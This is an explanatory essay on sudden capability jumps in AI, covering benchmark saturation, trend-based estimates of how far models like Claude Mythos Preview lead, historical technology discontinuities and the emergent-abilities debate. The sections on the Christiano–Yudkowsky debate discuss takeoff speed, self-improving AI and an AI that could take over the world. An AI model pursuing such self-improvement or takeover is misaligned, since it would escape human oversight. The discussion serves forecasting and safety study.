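# Capability jumps in AI and the earlier models that foreshadow them

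## What counts as a capability jump, and what counts as a precursor

To the public, the chatbot ChatGPT seemed to arrive suddenly in November 2022. Its developer, OpenAI (2022), had used the methods behind an earlier model, InstructGPT, to build it from a GPT-3.5 model that finished training early that year.

A capability jump is an improvement in what AI systems can do that is much larger than the earlier trend on the same measure would predict. A precursor is an earlier model, result or method that shows a weaker, rarer or narrower form of a later capability. A model can score far above the trend and still have visible precursors. Public surprise is a poor way to identify either. OpenAI's own staff knew ChatGPT's predecessors and were not much impressed by it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, later told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

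### How developers make a model

The systems are mostly large language models, programs that take in text and produce more of it. Developers make them in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer feeds the model a very large body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, until it predicts well what comes next. Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model from the US developer Anthropic, was pretrained on public internet material, other public and private datasets, and material generated by other models, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). A pretrained model continues a passage fluently, but the user has to supply examples of the pattern wanted to get it to do a task.

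Post-training turns that predictor into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent. For ChatGPT, OpenAI did this in three steps. Human trainers first wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked several answers to the same message from best to worst, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, on these rankings. Finally, OpenAI adjusted the chatbot so that the reward model scored its answers higher, and repeated the process several times. Post-training can also produce a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers.

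Developers usually add software around the finished model, such as web search, file access or the means to run code. Afridi, Ullah and colleagues argue in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) that this makes "the model" and "the deployed system" hard to separate. OpenAI's GPT-5, for instance, consists of a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them. Anthropic provided an even clearer example in June 2026 by releasing one set of weights under two names. Only vetted partners can use Claude Mythos 5, while Claude Fable 5 is open to everyone but passes cybersecurity requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). On cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 scores far higher than Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8. A claim about a capability jump therefore has to specify the system as well as the weights.

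A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time. Models now lose that status quickly. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, but as of July 2026 no later model had led for much more than three months.

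### Scores and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so scores from different models can be compared. CyberGym, one of the tests that Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) covers, contains 1,507 known software flaws. The model receives a description of each flaw and has to write an input that crashes the program, and the crash counts only if it does not also occur in the repaired version. The score is the share of flaws on which the model succeeds. It is less certain what benchmark scores imply about other work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard the organisation sets for employees, including the two at the top of its index.

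Percentage scores also have a ceiling, which distorts comparisons near the top. A five-point rise removes a tenth of a model's errors if it starts from 50%, but half of them if it starts from 90%. The ceiling can be well below 100%. Epoch AI estimated that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to act on, so it treats 95% as full marks. For ExploitGym, a harder test of 898 flaws, it treats 65% as full marks because the test's makers estimated that only 60–70% of the flaws allow the attack the task requires.

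A benchmark is saturated when models score so near the achievable maximum that it no longer tells them apart. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) split this into two conditions: the top models are statistically indistinguishable, and their scores approach the ceiling. If only the first holds, they call it stagnation, which a new kind of model may end. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the gap's standard error. The index equals 1 when the two scores are the same and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error.

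In an invented test of 10,000 questions, the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90%. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root, here 100, so that very large tests do not dominate the results. R is then about 0.49 and the index about 0.78, which they class as high. If the fifth-best model scored 80% instead, the index would be 0.002. Of the 60 benchmarks they graded, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more.

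That count deserves some caution. When the researchers used the number of questions instead of its square root, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, although the ranking hardly changed. The index also measures only how tightly the top scores cluster, so some of the 29 may have stalled at low scores. Saturation isn't a defect in itself, since on a valid test it can mean that models have mastered the task.

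Saturation makes jumps harder to identify because a large improvement can barely show on a test where every model already scores near the top, and because the record starts again when developers move to harder tests. Epoch AI found that most tests on which GPT-3 scored meaningfully were saturated before GPT-5 appeared, which leaves few direct comparisons across the three generations from GPT-3 to GPT-5. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, several models now exceed 90%. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 among the models whose developers report no MMLU score. Saturation may be the reason, though cost or marketing could also explain an omission.

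### Sudden relative to what

Whether a model counts as a jump depends on a line through earlier models. A complete claim states which measure the line is on, which models it runs through and what period it covers. The size of the departure can then be expressed in time:

months ahead of trend = (model's score − trend line's prediction for its date) ÷ (trend's rise per year ÷ 12)

Suppose a trend line rises 12 points a year, or one point a month, and a new model scores 6 points above it. The model is 6 months ahead of the trend, because the line would take another 6 months to reach that score.

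The slope of the trend matters as much as a model's gap above it. Epoch AI estimates that the highest score on the ECI has risen about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A score six points above the trend is therefore a lead of about five months at the faster rate and a year at the slower one.

Whether a model counts as a jump also depends on the measure, and estimates of Mythos Preview's lead in cybersecurity differ. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a known flaw). It put the model about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis of public scores, puts Mythos Preview at most a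 few weeks ahead on cybersecurity, level with GPT-5.5. It finds a lead of a month or two across many other benchmarks and roughly three months on the programming test SWE-bench Pro, where memorised answers may have helped.

Much of the disagreement over cybersecurity probably arose because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and because many of the first tests were nearly saturated. Later tests with more headroom showed a difference between the two models, so the 7-month figure is the better estimate for writing exploits. It does not extend to finding flaws. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for that skill and saw signs that earlier models were already very good at it.

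General-purpose models are often uneven in this way. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's model set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

Whether a model counts as a jump also depends on whose trend it is compared with, since it can be a jump for its maker and much less of one for the field. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview to be above the trend of its own earlier models, with large error bars. But Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that Anthropic had been lagging on the ECI and may simply have caught up. Todd adds that a single data point should barely change anyone's estimate of the trend.

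That last point depends on the difference between a jump, which lifts scores to a higher level but may leave their rate of growth unchanged, and a change of pace, which makes them rise faster. Both can happen at once. Epoch AI found that, on three measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best overall fit, with a one-off jump for reasoning models and a trend two to three times as fast. A fourth measure showed no acceleration.

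### Four dates

Each score on a trend line needs a date, which could be when the developer trains the model, when its own staff first use it, when it announces the model, or when the public can use it. Training has no single date because it happens over a period of time. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs of up to about nine months can make economic sense.

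Mythos Preview shows how far apart internal use, announcement and public release can be. During training, Anthropic saw early indications that the model would be very capable, and it held a 24-hour safety review before opening an early version to its staff on 24 February 2026. It announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, but decided against a general release and gave access only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The public got a newer model, Fable 5, on 9 June, 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff had begun to use Mythos Preview. Fable 5 hands cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, so general users still did not get the skills that had caused the alarm.

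A model's calculated lead depends on the date assigned to it, which has to be the date of the version that produced the score. Dating Mythos Preview by first internal use instead of announcement would move it six weeks earlier on a rising trend line and increase its lead by about 1.4 months. That would overstate the lead, because the April version was much stronger than the early one.

### Kinds of precursor

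Precursors come in several forms, and some models fit more than one.

- A model may succeed at part of the same task: ExploitBench, a test of attacks on a browser's JavaScript engine, gives credit for 16 separate capabilities, so a model can score well before it gains full control.
- A model may complete the whole task, but rarely, as Anthropic's earlier models did with exploits that run an attacker's code, before Mythos Preview managed them often.
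- Researchers may show that a method works on a small model or a narrow problem before anyone applies it at the frontier.
- A company may already have a model that outsiders cannot use, as Anthropic did in March 2026.
- An earlier model may be a lower point on a trend, as OpenAI's o1-mini was with an ECI score of 136.6 in September 2024, 21 months before Fable 5 reached 162.5.

A precursor can show that a capability is coming without showing when. One rare success shows that a model can produce the result, but not how fast models are improving. Several dated results on the same measure give a rate of improvement, which allows a forecast if the trend holds. Public release dates are harder to predict because they depend on company decisions that test scores don't measure. According to the account Willison quotes, OpenAI had planned to shelve its chatbot in the autumn of 2022 but changed course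 that November, after the alternatives failed to catch on among its staff.

A weak result counts as a precursor only after a stronger one has followed, so any search that starts from famous successes will find precursors almost everywhere. To learn how often weak results lead to strong ones, a researcher would also have to count those that didn't.

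## The argument that a weaker version usually comes first

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that before anyone builds AI far more capable than people, someone will build a slightly worse version, because it is easier to build. He expected this earlier system to change the world a great deal already. He therefore forecast that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

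The mechanism is money. Suppose a developer can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, Christiano reasoned, someone else could almost certainly have justified raising half that sum for a weaker system, and would have had six months of enormous profits. This reasoning has four premises:

- A worse version becomes possible earlier, because it takes less money or skill.
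- The worse version is valuable enough to pay for itself.
- Several groups can see that value and can afford the work.
- The gap between the two versions is long enough for people to build and use the worse one.

The claim that worse versions become possible earlier is close to a truism, and Christiano's main critic grants it. Whether anyone builds the worse version first depends mostly on how valuable it is and whether developers have rivals. Nobody has a commercial reason to build a system half as good if it earns nothing, and a group that alone knows how to build the strong version can go straight to it.

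Human evolution looks like a counterexample, since chimpanzees have brains much like ours but almost no technology. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, and that a trait can change abruptly when nothing selects for it. Developers do try to make AI useful, so he expects its usefulness to rise more steadily.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this point in a long written exchange. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe, granted that people will always be able to find, in hindsight, earlier systems that foreshadowed the final one, but he argued that this tells us little. For example, the first nuclear reactor had an almost critical predecessor, but it was the same pile an hour earlier.

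The reactor also illustrates Yudkowsky's claim that the quantity that changes smoothly may not be the one that matters. In a chain reaction, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If every generation is 0.999 times the size of the last, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size after 10,000 generations. If that multiplication factor is slightly higher, at 1.001, the reaction grows about 22,000-fold instead. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves itself could behave this way.

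Yudkowsky made the same objection to the step from technology to impact. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, combined mostly familiar techniques but still broke the trend in playing strength. No forerunner of Bitcoin had 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. A precursor that contains most of the technology may therefore have almost none of the effect, which weakens the premise that worse versions are profitable. Yudkowsky also doubted that rivals would be there to build these worse versions, arguing that much invention happens where few people have invested, as with the Wright brothers' aircraft or the small team behind AlphaGo.

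A week later Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky continued the discussion, and hindsight became the main issue. Yudkowsky complained that "trend lines permit anything", because someone can always search the past for a measure on which a surprise looks predictable. One of his examples was a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which extrapolated the price of computing. Moravec predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would be powerful enough for a humanlike machine before 2010, and that a $1,000 personal computer would match it by 2030. A later reader can treat whichever date turns out to be more accurate as the book's forecast.

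### Christiano's answer

Christiano replied that his graph of Go programs dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. Programs had gained about one stone, a unit of handicap, each year since 1980. DeepMind's first version of AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of about four years earlier. Extra computing power during play explained one of those stones, so the gain was roughly in line with the earlier trend.

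The same graph gives Christiano's view less support on DeepMind's later Go system. He estimated that it was 3,200 points above the best 2012 program on Elo, a rating scale for players, while the earlier trend was about 200 points a year. That is 16 years of progress in about five, which put the system 11 years ahead of the trend. After allowing for better hardware and inflated ratings, Christiano reduced this to about 10 years, and agreed that it was much larger than the five-year jump he had first suggested. A measure chosen beforehand therefore removed most of the surprise from AlphaGo's first victories, but it also confirmed a large jump soon afterwards.

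Christiano explained the jump in Go by investment. Individual programmers had set the pace until a large laboratory arrived, and he thought big jumps come mostly in areas where few people work. Innovations start small and crude. As they become valuable, they attract money and competitors, and progress becomes more predictable. He added that the cases of smooth progress were not handpicked, and asked for examples, other than nuclear weapons, of technologies that had the kind of sudden impact Yudkowsky expected from AI.

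Christiano also offered to bet on almost any measurable question, including how long AI would take to go from a typical school pupil's mathematics to an olympiad medallist's. Yudkowsky had few specific predictions for the period before the final phase. One was that AI would pass through the human range on narrow tasks faster and faster. Christiano replied that if their forecasts agreed until the final phase, neither could claim the better record, which seems right. The hindsight objection is a good reason to distrust graphs drawn afterwards, but no forecast follows from it.

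Christiano and Yudkowsky's remaining disagreement was mostly about timing. Both accepted that an AI that needed two years to improve itself to vastly superhuman ability would come before one that needed two hours. Christiano expected the slower system to come years earlier, with successive doublings of AI output taking a year, then six months, then three months. Yudkowsky thought the interval between the two systems could be far shorter. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Evidence may not change either camp's view much, since, according to *Continuity assumptions*, researchers can often reinterpret what they observe to fit the view they started with.

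### How often technologies have jumped

The history of other technologies gives a rough check on how unusual large jumps are. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) collected possible cases of what the group calls discontinuities. For each case, the researchers chose a measure, assembled its history, and compared each new record with an extrapolation of earlier ones.

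The researchers expressed the difference in years of earlier progress, much like the months-ahead-of-trend figure for AI models. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. On that trend, it would be 610 today. If a new invention reaches 800, the extra 190 units equal 95 years of progress at the earlier rate, so this is a 95-year discontinuity. The researchers recorded discontinuities of more than ten years and classed those of 100 years or more as large. They then judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough to call the departure from it "robust".

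*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 38 trends in its full results, although it gives the number as 37 at one point. Twelve of the trends (32%) contained at least one large, robust discontinuity, and ten events produced these discontinuities.

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
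| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s | Ship size | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | More than 100 |
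| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

The researchers picked cases that seemed likely to contain a jump, drawing on their own knowledge, online searches and outside suggestions, for which they had offered a bounty. The 32% is therefore at best a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Even in this sample, only 1.4% of new data points were large, robust discontinuities, though these accounted for 14% of total progress on average. Grace concluded that such jumps were more common than she had thought, but still not very common.

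Some famous breakthroughs had strong predecessors. Penicillin did not put the decline in US syphilis deaths even ten years ahead of its earlier trend, because doctors already had a drug that worked nearly as well, though patients found it much more unpleasant. Nuclear weapons greatly increased explosive energy per weight, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in destruction per dollar. The first Atlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

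The size of a jump also depends on the curve used for the earlier trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which fits the growth of British warships better. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* makes a similar point about world output over 10,000 years, which a hyperbola fits well even though the Industrial Revolution looks explosive on that scale. A flexible enough curve can fit almost any jump, so Yudkowsky's complaint about hindsight has some force here too.

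Trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, including the less certain ones, against 0.7 for all other trends. This fits Christiano's idea that quantities people care less about change more abruptly, since features are desirable but aren't the main purpose of the product. Grace also noticed that 15 trends had sharp changes of pace, and in 14 of them at least one of these changes coincided with a discontinuity. She called this a quick observation that needed checking, but if it holds, a jump may be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

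The two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition, showed no jump of ten years or more. This is weak evidence of smoothness, because ten years is a very long time in a field that moves this fast. A chess result in 2008 was eye-catching at only four years ahead of trend, and the estimated seven-month lead of Claude Mythos Preview in writing exploits would have fallen far short of the ten-year threshold.

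### A less selective sample

Nuño Sempere, who had separately studied ship sizes for AI Impacts, tried to get a better estimate of how often technologies make such jumps. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind, and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, or 24% of the sample. He then guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving four in 50, or roughly one in ten.

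This sample avoids the worst of the selection effect, but the measurements are much rougher. Sempere relied mainly on Wikipedia entries and his own judgement, and acknowledged that someone interested in discontinuities might see too many. He gave AI a 30% chance of a large and robust discontinuity, but admitted this was a guess. He had raised that figure partly because GPT-3 might have been a jump for language models. A commenter objected that OpenAI had built GPT-3 by following a known relationship between size and performance, which made it a central example of continuous progress.

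One of the AI Impacts researchers thought that even the one-in-ten figure might be too high, because a broad category such as robotics contains many technologies and will probably contain a jump somewhere even if each technology rarely has one. Sempere checked his data and found that big discontinuities were equally common in broad and narrow categories, at 24%, though medium-sized ones were more common in the broad group. Since the data cover only 50 technologies judged by one person, the safest reading is that big jumps happen in a minority of cases but often enough to plan for. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* goes further and finds no convincing argument that a jump is more likely in AI than the base rate, which it calls extremely low.

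### When the weaker version is missing or unnoticed

The commercial argument is much weaker when there are only a few capable developers. A lone developer may still build weaker versions before a strong one, since it has to test its methods, but no rival forces it to sell them. A rich newcomer can also make years' worth of progress in a short time by spending far more than anyone before it, as happened in Go. Christiano said that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if developers spent $1 trillion on research in a single year after spending $100 billion in all previous years combined.

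Thresholds create a different difficulty, because the precursor may be visible only on another measure. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909, so with enough range it would have been about six years ahead of the shipping trend. But an aeroplane could not count towards the record for crossing the Atlantic until it could fly some 1,600 miles. By the time one could, in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner, so 16 years of gains appeared in the record at once.

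Anyone plotting the range of aircraft could have predicted this. Grace points out that an observer of rocket speeds could also have predicted the ballistic missile's jump. An unpowered projectile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean, so the first missile to succeed was bound to beat the record by a huge margin. Such predictions are possible only if the observer knows where the threshold lies. Physicists discovered fission only shortly before the Manhattan Project, which left little time to track progress towards a bomb. No one has located a comparable threshold for AI, and *AGI is not a milestone* rejects the nuclear analogy, arguing that a system's impact depends greatly on the environment in which people use it.

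A weak version can be public and still give little warning. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that became superconducting at around 30 kelvin, which was surprising mainly because of what it was made from. Others immediately searched similar materials, and within a year one had passed 90 kelvin. There is less agreement about OpenAI's programming model Codex, from 2021. Yudkowsky said it had "suddenly popped into existence", far ahead of any assistant that people could already use. Christiano considered it a demonstration that was still too weak to be useful, which was the kind of early version he expected.

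A precursor may make no difference to people outside the field. A critic of Sempere's exercise asked whether the progress of large ships had looked continuous to the Aztecs. He argued that a few specialists watching a number rise, without knowing where it will lead, do not make a development gradual for everyone else.

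## How steady improvement can look sudden on a test

Many AI tests give no marks unless every part of an answer is right, so a model can improve without its score rising. Early aircraft likewise improved without affecting the Atlantic speed record until one could cross the whole ocean.

Suppose a task has n steps and one mistake ruins the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, however the other steps went, it completes the whole task with probability p^n. For a task of 30 steps, this gives:

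| Steps right | Average mistakes in 30 steps | Whole tasks right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | About one in a billion |
| 80% | 6 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3 | 4% |
| 95% | 1.5 | 21% |
| 99% | 0.3 | 74% |

Across three models, the step score rises from 90% to 95% to 99%, which looks like slow progress near a ceiling, while the all-or-nothing score rises from 4% to 21% to 74%. The earlier climb from 50% to 80% of steps is much larger, but it leaves the all-or-nothing score at almost zero. Going from 80% to 81% of steps adds about 0.06 percentage points to that score, while going from 98% to 99% adds 19.

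The formula also gives the longest task that a model completes half the time: about 7 steps at 90% step accuracy, 14 at 95% and 69 at 99%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that small gains in step accuracy can bring large gains in task length when accuracy is already high. Its experiments showed that real models depart from the formula, because their step accuracy changes during a long task and they sometimes correct their mistakes, so the formula is better for explaining the shape of a curve than for predicting a particular score.

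A cut-off can have the same effect on a task with only one step. Multiple-choice tests usually give a mark if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. On a question with two options, the mark goes from 0 to 1 when the probability of the right one rises from 49% to 51%. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities, falls only from 0.52 to 0.48 (lower is better). Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply.

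### The dispute over emergent abilities

Sudden rises of this kind became a major research topic after *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of them. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and argued that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted such abilities. Most of its examples came from plotting published test scores against the computing power used in training.

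On one arithmetic test, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and Google's LaMDA models scored close to zero until they reached 68 billion. On another test, about the meaning of words in context, even the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause. But Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the major design changes they had suggested.

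These thresholds varied between model families. Wei and colleagues listed 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance, although the larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models had not. They suggested better training data and differences in design as possible reasons.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" considered whether the scoring rules caused the jumps. On six tasks with sudden jumps, it measured cross-entropy loss, which falls as a model gives more probability to the correct answer. The loss fell even among small models whose ordinary scores were still near chance. But the paper considered scoring an incomplete explanation, since jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where a lack of partial credit for intermediate steps doesn't explain them. The loss also couldn't be used to predict the model size at which the ordinary score would rise.

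Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, went much further and argued that the choice of metric probably explained the reported jumps. They started from the observation that a model's loss usually falls smoothly as the model grows. For illustration, they assumed a power law for the loss on each token, the small unit of text that a model reads and writes:

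- loss per token = (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is negative
- probability that a token is right: p = exp(−loss)
- chance that all L tokens of an answer are right ≈ p^L
- average number of wrong tokens ≈ L × (1 − p)

The third line repeats the 30-step example with tokens as the steps. It rises sharply for long answers, while the number of wrong tokens falls smoothly. The formula assumes that errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that this is false, but they found that the resulting curves looked much like the published jumps.

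The researchers then tested the idea on GPT-3 and its InstructGPT versions, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. Under exact-match scoring, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or substituted to reach the right answer. Performance now improved smoothly with size, a difference that could come only from the scoring.

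Small test sets contributed to the illusion of a sudden jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more problems, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. A test cannot measure success rates much below one divided by its number of questions. In the 30-step example, a model with 80% step accuracy has an 88% chance of scoring zero on 100 tasks, but would complete about 12 out of 10,000.

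Large gaps between model sizes can also make a rise look sharper. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, cite accuracies on three-digit addition of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. As a rough calculation, if a model must get three digits right and each is independent, those scores correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. The largest model is also more than 13 times the size of the next largest, with no measurements in between to show how the 72-point rise happened.

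For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues used published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Two metrics, multiple-choice marking and exact match, accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities reported there. That figure alone is weak evidence, since the two metrics may simply be very common. As a better test, the researchers took tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped under multiple-choice marking and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. They also warned that some apparent jumps could be due to chance, because there are so many combinations of tasks, metrics and model families.

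Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose. In one experiment, they trained image networks of different sizes to compress pictures and rebuild them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when the researchers counted only pictures rebuilt with an error below a chosen cut-off, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Such results show that a metric can produce a jump, but not that metrics produced every reported jump. The researchers said explicitly that language models might still have emergent abilities.

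Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people often want exact answers. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and any partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Edit distance is an odd measure of arithmetic because, if each digit is a token, 39 and 98 are equally far from 38, even though 39 is much closer in value. The same objection applies to computer code, where a single wrong character can stop a program from running.

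Wei accepted that a smooth measure would be very useful if it predicted the exact score, but had seen no substantial evidence that one could. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly objected in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that the Stanford paper did not explain how to predict which metrics would rise abruptly, or when. Windows on Theory adds that people often don't know how to divide a real task into simpler, predictable parts until someone has solved it.

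The two sides were partly answering different questions. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that small models had often been improving before their test scores moved, so there were precursors to measure. Wei argued that an ability may still become useful quite suddenly. Forecasting when that will happen also requires predicting the exact score from the smooth measure.

### Jumps that remain under smoother scores

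The choice of metric explains some of the jumps but not all, because some abrupt changes remain when researchers remove the cut-off. Wei gave the example of converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, where even cross-entropy loss changed sharply at a certain model size. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance during pretraining on MMLU and C-Eval, a test based on Chinese exams. Accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score all began to improve only after pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

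One reason is that training involves chance. A number called the random seed determines a model's initial weights and the order in which it sees its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, those that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and those that had mostly failed.

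Researchers usually train only one model at each size, so they see one draw from this distribution. Suppose the chance of success at three increasing sizes is 20%, 50% and 80%. One run at each size then has a 64% chance of giving either two failures followed by a success or one failure followed by two successes. Either result looks like a threshold, even though the chance of success rose steadily. In the addition experiment, the most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs mostly increased gradually.

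There was also a real threshold, but it came earlier. Runs first succeeded when the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, though most seeds still failed at those sizes. A researcher with only one run per size could easily have overestimated the minimum size.

To check whether exact-match scoring had produced the two groups, Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst-predicted token instead, and still found the two groups. In a related counting task, making the models wider lowered the average score over part of the range because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs kept improving.

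Training hundreds of large language models would have been too expensive, so the researchers partly reset existing ones by randomising the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They then trained these models further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mix, the 80 smaller models split into two groups, one scoring near 0% and the other scoring at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. All 80 larger models scored around 25% or higher.

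Loss on the right answers also split the smaller models into groups, so scoring by accuracy did not cause the split. But the models near 0% had failed to produce answers in the multiple-choice format, so their scores may not be a good measure of their knowledge. The experiment is better evidence that models suddenly learned the format than that they suddenly learned the subjects MMLU tests.

The outcomes separated more clearly in a grammar experiment by Zhao and colleagues, who trained 80 models of each size from different random seeds. The models had to turn sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into questions, and the training examples fit both moving the main auxiliary verb and moving the first one. Three-layer models scored around 70%, without splitting into groups. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule and applied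 it consistently.

### What changes inside the model

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) traced this kind of abrupt learning to attention heads, the components in most language models that determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. An attention pattern is sparse if only a few of those earlier tokens matter. To continue a repeated list, for example, the model has to find the matching place in the first copy and ignore almost everything else.

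The researchers used Pythia, a family of public models whose developers saved many copies of each during training. They studied models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. In one task, the model was given the numbers 1 to 9, followed by 1 to 8, and had to predict the next number, 9. Some of the smaller models never learned this, but all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied between seeds.

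Baherwani and colleagues measured the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so no cut-off could have created the jump. In the training runs they plotted, that probability stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. For most of the 143,000-step run, these copies are 1,000 steps apart, so the change took less than 1% of training. They saw similar jumps in three other tasks, including completing a numbered list and working out which of two people a sentence refers to.

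To test whether attention was responsible, they then inserted the attention patterns from the copy saved just after a jump into the copy saved just before it, leaving the rest of the earlier model unchanged. Transferring the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. In the number task, one important head attended to the previous token and another to the token the model had to copy, and the model needed both. The researchers had picked the heads with the largest individual effects, but the transfer is still good evidence that the earlier model mainly lacked the right attention patterns.

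Experiments with artificial data supported this explanation. In one task, each output depended on 8 of 16 binary inputs, and a small model made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers pushed its attention towards the correct inputs, it learned the task in under 1,000. Longer inputs made the right pattern harder to find, even when the rule stayed the same.

These results come from models with fewer than a billion parameters and from very simple skills, so they may not apply to frontier models. Different examples of the same task also produced jumps at different times, so an average over many questions could rise more smoothly than the probability on any one of them. The study supports an earlier hypothesis that pretraining loss falls smoothly because it combines a very large number of skills, each learned abruptly.

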